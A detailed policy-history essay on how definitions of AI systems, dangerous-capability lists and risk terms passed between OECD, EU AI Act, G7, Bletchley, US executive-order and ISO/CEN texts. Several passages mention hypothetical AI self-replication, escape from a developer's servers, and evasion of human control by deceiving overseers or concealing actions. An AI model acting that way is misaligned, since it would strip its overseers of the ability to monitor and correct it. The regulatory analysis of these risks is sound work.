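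But Parliament's text differed from the OECD's published definition. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* compared the two in March 2023, when the OECD definition still required "human-defined objectives" and used "real" where Parliament's used "physical". Eight months later, the OECD adopted Parliament's wording on both points.

### Whether the OECD wrote with the EU in mind

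According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the revision was meant to clarify that objectives may be explicit or implicit, stress the role of input from humans or machines, make clear that the definition covers generative AI, and reflect that some systems continue to evolve after deployment. The OECD also replaced "real" with "physical" for "clarity and alignment with other international processes". It didn't name the processes, but the AI Act is an obvious candidate.

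The timing also suggests this. The OECD was due to review the whole recommendation in 2024, five years after adopting it. While preparing for that review, it saw "a window of opportunity" to update the definition early. Its digital policy committee approved a draft on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November. The EU's negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act one month later.

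Press reports from the time directly connect the OECD's revision to the EU's AI Act. Euractiv, a news outlet that covers Brussels, reported the revision on 9 November. Its headline, which Trincado Castán cites, put the words "to inform EU's AI Act" in quotation marks. CR-online, in *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, expected the new definition to enter the EU's rules. The most detailed account is *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, an unsigned article that seems to retell Euractiv's reporting and therefore adds little independent support. It reports that members of the European Parliament knew the OECD was revising its definition and worded their own to anticipate the result. Negotiators from the Commission, Council and Parliament then reportedly suspended their talks on the definition until the OECD had finished. The article also reports that EU policymakers had seen the new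 text since mid-October, which is consistent with the date of the committee's approval.

The OECD therefore very likely timed its revision to suit the EU. It is harder to establish who wrote which words first. The Commission's 2021 proposal included "content", the Council's drafts from later that year included "infers", and Parliament's text of March 2023 included both "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". Of the OECD's main additions, only adaptiveness had no precedent in these EU definitions, although a British government white paper of March 2023 had made "adaptivity" one of its two defining features of AI. Judging by published dates alone, the OECD took more from the EU in 2023 than the EU took from the OECD. But if Parliament's negotiators were anticipating the OECD's revision, they may have borrowed some of the wording from unpublished OECD drafts.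 The OECD's expert group of 2019 also probably influenced the Council's use of "infers".

The two organisations also overlapped. In 2023, 22 of the EU's 27 members belonged to the OECD, and the Commission takes part in the OECD's work. Some experts advised both. In 2021, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley that Stuart Russell founded, sent the EU a paper that explained the difference between explicit and implicit objectives. In its example, a self-driving car has the explicit objective of getting from one place to another and the implicit objectives of not hitting pedestrians or breaking traffic laws. Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that both of the first definitions drew on, also helped write the short explanation of the revised definition that the OECD published in late 2023. This is consistent with the view that expert communities carry norms between institutions,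 though it doesn't show that the Berkeley paper caused either change.

Russell is also well known for his work on AI safety, particularly his warning that people often fail to specify what they want a machine to do. A language model may pick up objectives from its training data that its developers never wrote down and may not know about. Because the definition includes "implicit objectives", the law covers such a system. Implicit objectives are arguably the first idea from AI safety to enter binding EU law in this way, though only as part of the definition of AI. The definition imposes no duty that depends on whether those objectives are harmful.

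### The three texts compared

The wording of Article 3(1) of the AI Act mostly follows the OECD's 2023 revised definition, with one phrase from the 2019 version. Cavello and colleagues, however, list the Act among the texts that use the 2019 definition.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
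| Operation | can "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus "content" | as OECD 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | as OECD 2019 |
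| Adaptiveness | not mentioned | systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The change to the objectives widens the definition. According to the OECD, an objective can be implicit in rules that people have written, as when a driving system stops at red lights without any stated aim of avoiding accidents, or in training data, as when a language model learns to imitate human writing. Some systems also learn about their users' objectives only by interacting with them. Under the 2019 wording, a developer might have argued that nobody had defined the objectives of such systems. The philosopher Luciano Floridi considered the change a mistake because it seems to allow for machines with purposes of their own, which he regards as science fiction. The OECD answers in its explanatory memorandum that people can always trace an AI system's objectives,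 even implicit ones, back to a human who started its development. However, the definition itself no longer mentions humans.

The OECD and the EU differ most on the word "infers", although both use it in the same phrase. The OECD reads it broadly. Inference generally means the step in which a system produces an output from its inputs, but the OECD wants the phrase to cover building the model too. The AI Act uses the word to exclude ordinary software. Recital 12 calls the capability to infer a key characteristic of AI systems and explains that it goes beyond basic data processing. The recital also keeps the Council's exclusion of systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The OECD gives a driving system that only follows hand-written traffic rules as an example of an AI system with implicit objectives, but under recital 12 its maker could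 argue that it isn't an AI system. The argument might fail, because the recital also includes systems that infer from encoded knowledge. The Commission issued guidelines in 2025 to help clarify which systems the definition covers.

The other changes have simpler effects. Adding "content" makes clear that the definition covers generative AI. Parliament's version had needed a recital that classed content as a kind of prediction to do this. Changing "influencing" to "can influence" means that a system qualifies even if nobody has yet acted on its outputs. Replacing "real" with "physical" avoids implying that what happens online isn't real, and probably doesn't narrow the definition.

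Adaptiveness means that a system can keep changing after its release, like speech recognition that adjusts to its owner's voice. The OECD added it partly because the results of a safety test at release may no longer hold once the system has changed. Article 3(1) says only that a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness, so the phrase does not affect which systems the Act covers. If the article had said "exhibits" instead, developers of the many language models that do not change after training, even very capable ones, could have claimed that the Act did not cover their models.

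The EU put autonomy back into the main part of the definition. The OECD's 2023 text notes in a separate sentence that systems vary in autonomy, so a system with none might still qualify. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act requires that a system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which recital 12 interprets as some degree of independence from human involvement. A spam filter or a film recommender would meet this requirement. Autonomy thus became part of binding EU law as a feature that almost all AI has, and a legislature that wanted to regulate dangerous degrees of autonomy would have to use other words or add a threshold.

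### Mitchell's objections and the OECD's reasons

Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who wrote the chapter on the 2023 definition in Cavello and colleagues' handbook, thinks the revision made the definition worse. Mitchell says it uses machine-learning terms confusingly. In machine learning, an objective is normally a mathematical function that a developer writes down, so it isn't clear what an implicit objective would be. Mitchell suggests it could be like a robot setting itself the objective of fetching bread after a person tells it to make a sandwich. But a person still gave the first instruction, and the new wording obscures that person's role. Mitchell fears that this gives AI "a kind of mystique" and encourages hype.

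Mitchell has three objections to "infers". In everyday English the word suggests reasoning and judgement, so readers may conclude that any machine that infers also thinks. It also fits some systems badly, including the early chatbot ELIZA, which followed fixed rules, and the chess computer Deep Blue. Finally, inference in the technical sense is done by a model, while a product such as ChatGPT combines a model with other software and hand-written rules.

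Mitchell also considers the definition too broad. A traditional weather forecast takes in sensor readings, applies the equations of physics, and produces predictions that influence when farmers plant crops. Few people would call it AI, but it seems to meet every part of the definition. Yet the definition leaves out training data, which people often created and which Mitchell considers one of the most important matters for policy.

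The OECD can partly answer these objections. It discusses Deep Blue as an example of symbolic AI, in which programmers supply the rules and the machine reasons about future moves. Deep Blue qualifies under the OECD's broad understanding of inference because it works out a move from the position on the board. But this broad understanding also makes it harder to exclude the weather forecast, so answering the objection about Deep Blue strengthens the objection about breadth. The OECD more or less accepts this. It sees a continuum with "no clear red line" between AI and other software, calls its definition inclusive, and advises governments to add criteria when they use it for a specific purpose. That is reasonable for a recommendation, but a legislature that copies the definition has to add the criteria itself, as the EU did with recital 12 and with its categories of prohibited and high-risk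 uses.

The objection about human responsibility is harder to dismiss. The OECD addresses it in the memorandum, but a drafter who copies the two-sentence definition into a bill may leave out the memorandum. Restoring "human-defined objectives", though, would reopen the argument over systems that learn objectives nobody wrote down, which are among those a safety law would most need to cover. It would probably be safer to keep the definition wide and place responsibility on developers in the law's duties.

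Mitchell also doubts that the 2023 definition is well accepted in industry and knows of no practitioners who use it. In the same handbook, Walker reports widespread industry support for the OECD's definition, citing a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. The two claims are compatible because the association endorsed the earlier wording, in February 2023, and because companies can support a definition as a basis for legislation without using it in their engineering work.

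### The treaty copy

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which its Committee of Ministers adopted in May 2024, follows the OECD's 2023 definition most closely. Article 2 reproduces both sentences, except that it changes "can influence" to "may influence", writes out "artificial intelligence" in full and drops a comma. Unlike the EU's version, it keeps autonomy and adaptiveness in the second sentence, where the OECD had put them.

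In this case, the convention clearly borrowed from the OECD. A working draft from July 2023 had a quite different definition, covering "any algorithmic system" that uses statistical or other mathematical methods and either generates content or assists or replaces human decision-making. The drafters replaced it after the OECD revised its own definition. According to the convention's explanatory report, they drew the new definition from the one the OECD adopted on 8 November 2023 because of the quality of the OECD's work and the benefit of common terms across countries.

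The explanatory report also contains wording from the EU. It contrasts AI systems with simpler software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", a phrase that the Council of the EU introduced and recital 12 of the AI Act retains. The OECD's definition has no such limit. The Commission negotiated the convention on behalf of the EU while the AI Act was being completed, which may explain how the phrase got there. The report allows countries that join to specify the definition further in their own law without narrowing its scope. They cannot easily change Article 2 if the OECD revises its wording again, because an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it.

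## How a list of dangerous capabilities reached the EU AI Act, 2023–2024

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or copying itself onto other computers. In July 2023, the White House published a short list of such abilities in a set of company pledges. Six months later, the draft EU AI Act included an expanded version, but in a recital, which imposes no duties. The articles that do impose duties use different terms.

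### From the White House to the G7 and Bletchley

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains eight commitments made by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The first is about red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In that testing, the companies promised to pay particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and societal risks such as bias. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful overall than any model released by then, including GPT-4.

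The White House presented the pledges as a first step towards binding obligations, or what Abbott and Snidal call a way station. The companies intended to keep the pledges until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House also planned to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct".

The G7 published such a code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, on 30 October 2023. It calls on developers to take eleven actions, and the first includes an expanded version of the White House list. Some passages are almost identical. For example, both texts say that cyber capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications", and both call for an insider-threat programme in nearly the same words. Given the plan the White House had announced, the G7's drafters almost certainly worked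 from the American text.

Two days later, the first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, names 28 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the EU. It has no comparable list of capabilities, but it mentions control, which the two earlier lists do not. The EU's drafters combined the G7 list with the declaration's phrase on control in Recital 110 of the AI Act.

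| Topic | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who attends to the risks | companies "give significant attention to" them | organizations "commit to devote attention to" them "as appropriate" | governments are "especially concerned" | "international approaches" have "identified the need to pay attention to" them |
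| Weapons | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" | adds "nuclear" and "non-state actors" | "biotechnology" | keeps "nuclear", drops "non-state actors" |
| Cyber | systems can "aid" finding and exploiting vulnerabilities; notes defensive uses | adds "Offensive"; "aid" becomes "enable"; notes defensive uses | "cybersecurity" | keeps "offensive" and "enabled"; drops defensive uses |
| Tool use | "the capacity to control physical systems" | adds "interfere with critical infrastructure"; files the line under health and safety | not mentioned | keeps the addition; drops the reference to health and safety |
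| Self-replication | "capacity for models to make copies of themselves" | "Risks from models of making copies of themselves"; adds "training other models" | not mentioned | as G7 |
| Control | not mentioned | not mentioned | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | as Bletchley |

Dropping "non-state actors" changes only the emphasis, because the G7 had introduced them with "including" and so never excluded governments. Replacing "aid" with "enable" arguably sets a higher threshold. A model that saves a skilled hacker an hour aids the attack, but the hacker could have managed without it. Without the note on defensive uses, the recital treats the ability to find bugs only as a source of risk, although software companies want it for checking their own code.

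The change to the line on self-replication makes it harder to apply. A company can test whether a model has the capacity to copy itself, for instance by giving it access to a spare server and watching what it does. To assess the risk, the company also has to judge how likely the copying is and what harm would follow. The G7's wording therefore loses some of the precision that Schuett expected from definitions based on capabilities. The added phrase "training other models" also covers the routine practice of using large models to produce training data for smaller ones.

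The G7 also expanded the White House's line on societal risks, adding violations of privacy law, threats to democratic values, and the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". It defined none of these terms. Socol de la Osa compared the Code with the AI rules of G7 members, found them highly compatible, and proposed adding a common vocabulary for AI governance.

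The promise attached to the list became weaker as the list moved from one document to the next. In July 2023 named companies promised to examine the risks. In the G7 Code, organizations "commit" to the same task, but the Code is voluntary guidance, and the phrase "as appropriate" lets each developer decide which risks to examine. Recital 110 contains no commitment. In it, the EU's legislators reported the risks that international approaches had identified, without stating that these are systemic risks under the Act. The recital's opening sentence gives the legislators' own examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes.

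The phrase on control comes first in the recital's list, ahead of weapons. It is the Act's most direct reference to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, but it is vague. An "issue of control" could be a chatbot that ignores an instruction or a system that nobody can shut down. The phrase also doesn't specify whether the intent that counts is the developer's, the user's or the public's. A researcher writing in the *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk noted that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined". The vagueness may have made it easier for so many governments to sign the declaration.

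### The evidence of copying

Oddities in the wording of Recital 110 show that its drafters worked from the G7 Code. The White House wrote of weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 dropped the comma after "design", leaving "design acquisition", and the recital has the same mistake. The recital also repeats the G7's whole line about a chain reaction, including the awkward phrase "an entire domain activity". Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have produced both the mistake and the phrase independently.

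An earlier draft of the Act is even closer to the Code. The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), dated 26 January, includes the passage as Recital 60m. It keeps the G7's phrase "devote attention", which became "pay attention" in the published Act. The note left the text open to revision by lawyer-linguists, who check the wording of EU laws, so they probably made the change. They missed a word that the EU's drafters had left out when rearranging the G7's line on cyberattacks, and the final English version still refers to "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled".

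The phrase on control matches fourteen consecutive words of the Bletchley Declaration, starting with "potential intentional misuse". The combined passage therefore probably dates from the twelve weeks between the summit and the January draft. In that period negotiators reached their political agreement on 8 December 2023 and then worked on aligning the recitals with the articles.

People involved in the negotiations also confirm the G7's influence. *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that members of the European Parliament who helped draft the Act called some sections "directly inspired" by the Code. Its example is the section on codes of practice, not the list. The Japanese government, which had led the G7's work, paid for the paper. Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice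 for General-Purpose AI*, also describes the Act as inspired by the Code. Caroli was the lead technical negotiator for Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, according to IAPP's *Inside the EU AI Act negotiations*. These accounts are too general to prove that anyone copied the list, but the shared errors prove it well enough.

The EU had also helped to write what it copied. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* notes that the EU developed the principles behind the Code jointly with the G7's members. The "international approaches" in Recital 110 are therefore partly the EU's own work. The OECD's definition of an AI system had a similar history.

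Some governments that promoted the G7 text did not want it in a statute. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, which Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reproduces. They opposed "untested norms" for foundation models, the large models on which developers build many products. Instead, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", possibly based on the G7's principles, with no sanctions at first. They also opposed a separate tier of rules for the most powerful models. Shaffer and Pollack describe a similar strategy, in which governments use soft law to hold off hard law. It worked only in part. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reports that, under the December agreement, codes complement the binding rules rather than replace them. The Act also has a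 separate tier for powerful models.

### What the articles use instead

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1998 that the preamble to an EU law has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. The AI Act's binding terms on systemic risk are in Articles 3 and 51. Recital 110, which is part of the preamble, can therefore help a court interpret "systemic risk", but it cannot add self-replication or loss of control to a definition that doesn't cover them.

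Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded" in the leading general-purpose AI models. It does not name any specific capability, dangerous or not. The wording resembles the Bletchley Declaration, which describes frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The EU may have borrowed this phrase too, but its drafters could more easily have come up with it independently than the phrase on control, because it is a more obvious description.

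If the EU did borrow the declaration's list, it applied it to fewer kinds of AI. The declaration also covers "specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A model that can only design proteins might help someone make a toxin, so it would count as frontier AI under the declaration. It would probably not be a general-purpose AI model under the Act, because it can't perform a wide range of tasks.

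Article 3(65) then defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the company that trains a model to the businesses that build products with it.

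If only the most advanced models can copy themselves onto outside servers, the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Thousands of uncontrolled copies could plausibly threaten public security. The value chain requirement is harder to meet. If a model escapes from its developer's computers before any customer has used it, the copies spread through the internet, but arguably not through the value chain. A regulator could answer that the definition requires only that the risk *can* spread that way, as it might if customers later received the same model.

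Recital 110 also lists bias, but simple hiring software can discriminate too, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from January 2024, found that most of the risks OpenAI had listed for GPT-4 were already present in smaller models. Self-replication was still hypothetical, so the definition may suit some of the more speculative items on the list better than the familiar ones. The analysis raises the question of why a known risk should fall outside the rules if it later becomes systemic. *Lineage Entries*, by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues in the Aspen Digital handbook, reports that stakeholders argued about the same question when they drafted the EU's code of practice.

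The term "systemic risk" was in binding EU law before the AI Act. The Digital Services Act of 2022 required the largest online platforms to assess systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. Negotiators could therefore build the new tier around an established legal concept, whereas "issues of control" had no legal history. This may be why the borrowed list stayed in the recital, although the published drafts do not give a reason.

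### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Under Article 51, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). This threshold refers to total operations, not operations per second, though some commentaries confuse the two.

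A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations and stays under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it needs about 1.02 × 10^25, and the presumption applies, although the two models would probably have almost the same abilities.

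Under Recital 111, the total also includes computation used outside the main training run to improve the model before its release, such as for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

The provider of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider can dispute the classification, but the Commission's guidelines require it to show, from the model's capabilities, that the model doesn't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The burden of proof therefore falls on the provider, which knows the model best.

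The threshold of 10^25 operations was a compromise. According to the Council's note, Parliament had wanted a lower threshold and the Council had wanted 10^26. The analysis *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* puts the range under discussion at 10^21 to 10^26. It also cites a July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, which suggested that any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 operations could be treated as potentially having "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The EU adopted this method with a threshold ten times lower, but replaced "dangerous" with "high-impact". The analysis found it unclear whether the two terms mean the same thing. Their definitions differ, since a model could lead the field in translation and mathematics and still be no help to someone building a weapon.

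Critics disagree about whether the threshold covers too few models or measures the wrong thing. The day after the political agreement, law professor Hacker (2023) argued that it was too high because only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models exceeded it. Lenhart and colleagues argue that better data and more efficient designs can improve a model without extra computation, so developers might aim to stay just below the threshold instead of making their models safer. But they also note that developers know how much computation they have used, an advantage that capability tests lack. The Council's draft recital similarly says that companies plan large training runs in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether the rules will apply.

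Another difficulty is that the threshold is fixed, while Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced ones, which keep improving. A model trained with just over 10^25 operations in 2026 may be far behind the leaders, yet the law still presumes that it matches them. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so by a delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without a full new vote. The figure was still 10^25 in the version of the Act consolidated on 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus.

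Autonomy and tool use have some effect outside Recital 110. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the threshold, it must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act. Recital 111 gives some of them, including the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". A highly autonomous model could therefore come under the stricter rules even if its training used relatively little computation, but only if the Commission found its capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the leading models. Autonomy counts as evidence of how advanced a model is, but the Act doesn't limit how autonomous a model can be.

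### The reference to international approaches

Soft law can also enter through the Act's codes of practice. Under Article 56, the EU's AI Office encourages and facilitates these codes, "taking into account international approaches". Recital 116 repeats the phrase, and the words "international approaches" also introduce the list in Recital 110. Article 56 doesn't specify a text or edition, and the drafters of a code can consider the G7's wording and then reject it. This is much weaker than incorporation by reference, but it lets drafters take account of later international texts without the EU having to amend the Act.

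Some members of Parliament told CSIS that the G7 Code was the best starting point for the EU's codes. They supported developing it until companies that followed it could benefit from a presumption of conformity with the EU's requirements. This would have given the G7's list considerable legal weight, because a company could have relied on it to show that it had met its duties under the Act. CSIS found the Code's eleven principles too vague for developers to implement and urged the G7 to add detail by February 2025.

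The EU wrote its own code of practice instead. Article 56(2) provides for codes to identify the "type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level", and Recital 110 was an obvious starting point. Caroli found that the first draft, published in November 2024, classified systemic risks using elements already implicit in the recital. The final code lists loss of control among the risks that companies must assess.

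### The American order that named evasion of human control

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on the day that the G7 published its Code, included human control in a definition. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one with tens of billions of parameters or more that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples:

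1. "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically
3. "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or concealing what the model does

The first two resemble lines in the G7 Code but set a higher bar, with qualifiers such as "substantially", "non-experts" and "powerful". The order's definition needed more careful wording than the Code because it had legal consequences. Under the order, the Commerce Department had to require reports from companies developing such models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Technical safeguards did not take a model outside the definition, so a company could not avoid it by training its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

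The third example comes closer to loss of control than anything in the AI Act's articles. It is also more specific than the Bletchley phrase because it states how the model escapes control. It clearly covers a model that hides its actions from the people monitoring it, but not one that openly ignores a command to stop or works too fast for anyone to follow. The definition could still cover those models, since "such as" means that the three examples are not exhaustive. Because the third example concerns what a model can do, the definition could apply before any model had escaped anyone's control.

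In commentary published that week by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative" but added that the leading models already had nascent abilities suggesting that future systems could pose them. The definition also spread within the US government. NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, used it, including all three examples, in a report on models whose weights anyone can download.

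The EU did take one definition from the order, or from a source that both used. Article 3(67) of the AI Act and section 3(m) of the order define a floating-point operation with an identical technical sentence of more than thirty words. Any common source would have to contain that whole sentence. The Act's operative text, however, has no counterpart to the order's phrase "the evasion of human control".

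President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A president can revoke an executive order alone, whereas removing Article 3(65) from the AI Act would take a new EU law. The replacement policy has a narrower focus. Under an order of June 2026, agencies decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order gave the agencies until 1 August to define the term. Companies can choose whether to submit models for review. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

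Federal policy still addresses control. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the June order calls for national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It applies to the government's own systems and imposes no general duty on developers. The 10^26-operation threshold has since reappeared in state laws on frontier models, and the order's definition of a floating-point operation remains in force in the EU.

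## How technical standards define risk, autonomy and controllability, 2022–2026

Technical standards are as voluntary as the G7's code, but some carry far more weight in EU law. A joint committee of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes most international AI standards. Legislators can copy the wording of these standards into EU law, as they did with the definition of "risk". The wording can also enter through a harmonised standard, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. ISO's definitions of autonomy and controllability might still enter that way, although ISO and the EU mean very different things by "autonomy".

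### The copied definition of risk

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of ...". ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises standards writers on safety, uses the same wording without the "an". Webinar slides from artificialintelligenceact.eu (2024) and a blog post by Matrix One, a medical software company, connect the two texts.

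However, the wording probably reached the AI Act through earlier binding EU law, as the EU's definition of personal data did, rather than straight from the Guide. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices already contained the Guide's definition, and its 2019 regulation on market surveillance refers to "the probability of an occurrence of a hazard causing harm", with the extra "an". Matrix One reports that the Commission unofficially considered a definition of risk superfluous because EU product law already had one, and that Parliament received requests to add it anyway.

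The Guide also defines harm, as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The AI Act copies the definition of "risk" but not that of "harm", and applies "risk" to fundamental rights as well, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. An engineer can estimate how often a saw will injure someone and how badly. If a program ranks women's job applications too low, an auditor can count the errors, but there is no agreed scale for how severely each one harms a right. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* describes this as a puzzle, because the definition implies numbers while harm to fundamental rights has to be judged qualitatively. Loss of control poses a different problem, because its severity could be enormous but a company has hardly any past cases from which to estimate its probability.

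ISO's management standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, its general standard on risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are normally the organisation's own. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes the standard's description of risk management as activities to "direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard on managing AI, also defines risk as an effect of uncertainty.

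Suppose a bank's AI program wrongly rejects loan applicants from one district. Under the AI Act's definition, the bank has to consider the harm to the applicants. Under ISO 31000, it could record a small risk if the rejections lost it little business and were unlikely to lead to lawsuits. The difference is smaller in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 separately requires organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society. But a company still can't comply with the AI Act just by reusing its ISO risk register.

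### How a standard gains legal effect

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, high-risk AI systems that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to conform only to the requirements that the standard covers. High-risk systems include recruitment programs and AI in medical devices. The Act states its requirements for these systems in general terms, on matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 14, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee a system, but leaves open what the controls should look like or how to test them. If a harmonised standard specifies these details, its definitions will in practice determine what most companies build.

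In a 2023 decision, cited in its *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, does the work. The Commission later revised the request to match the final Act. According to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the presumption of conformity covers Articles 9 to 15.

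CEN and CENELEC often adopt ISO texts unchanged, which can save time, and they did so with ISO/IEC 22989, the standard on AI terminology. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023) records that CEN approved it as a European Standard on 26 June 2023, which obliges national standards bodies to adopt it without alteration. This approval does not make it a harmonised standard, so a company gains no presumption of conformity by following it.

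The management standards did not fit the Act well. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. According to the slides of *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body, neither ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, nor ISO/IEC 42001 matches these obligations. For example, neither covers a strategy for complying with the regulation. The standards' definition of risk was a further obstacle, because the Act requires providers to manage risks to other people.

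JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard on quality management, EN 18286. BSI calls it "regulation-born" because its structure follows Article 17. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* calls it "home-grown", in contrast to a draft that JTC 21 was taking from ISO. ISO's wording can still enter a European standard, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether each standard accurately reflects the Act before citing it in the Official Journal. It could refuse to cite a standard whose definition of autonomy or risk conflicted with the law.

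### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted "an exceptional package of measures" to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

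EN 18286, the first standard in support of the Act, had been published by 30 July 2026, when CEN-CENELEC announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). On 14 October the EU published the decision that gave it legal effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Smith had described the draft as intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, but the Commission's request mentions only Articles 9 to 15, so it is not obvious how far that presumption extends.

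By then the EU had postponed the rules that the standards were meant to support. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). It moved the start date of the main requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the requirements now apply from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same dates. The Omnibus's recitals give the delayed standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

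Companies have no legal duty to use the standards, yet their absence delayed binding law by more than a year. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have linked the two even more closely, starting the rules once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on the present dates at the latest. The final text fixes the dates, so JTC 21 can't delay the law again just by missing another deadline, although legislators could still amend it.

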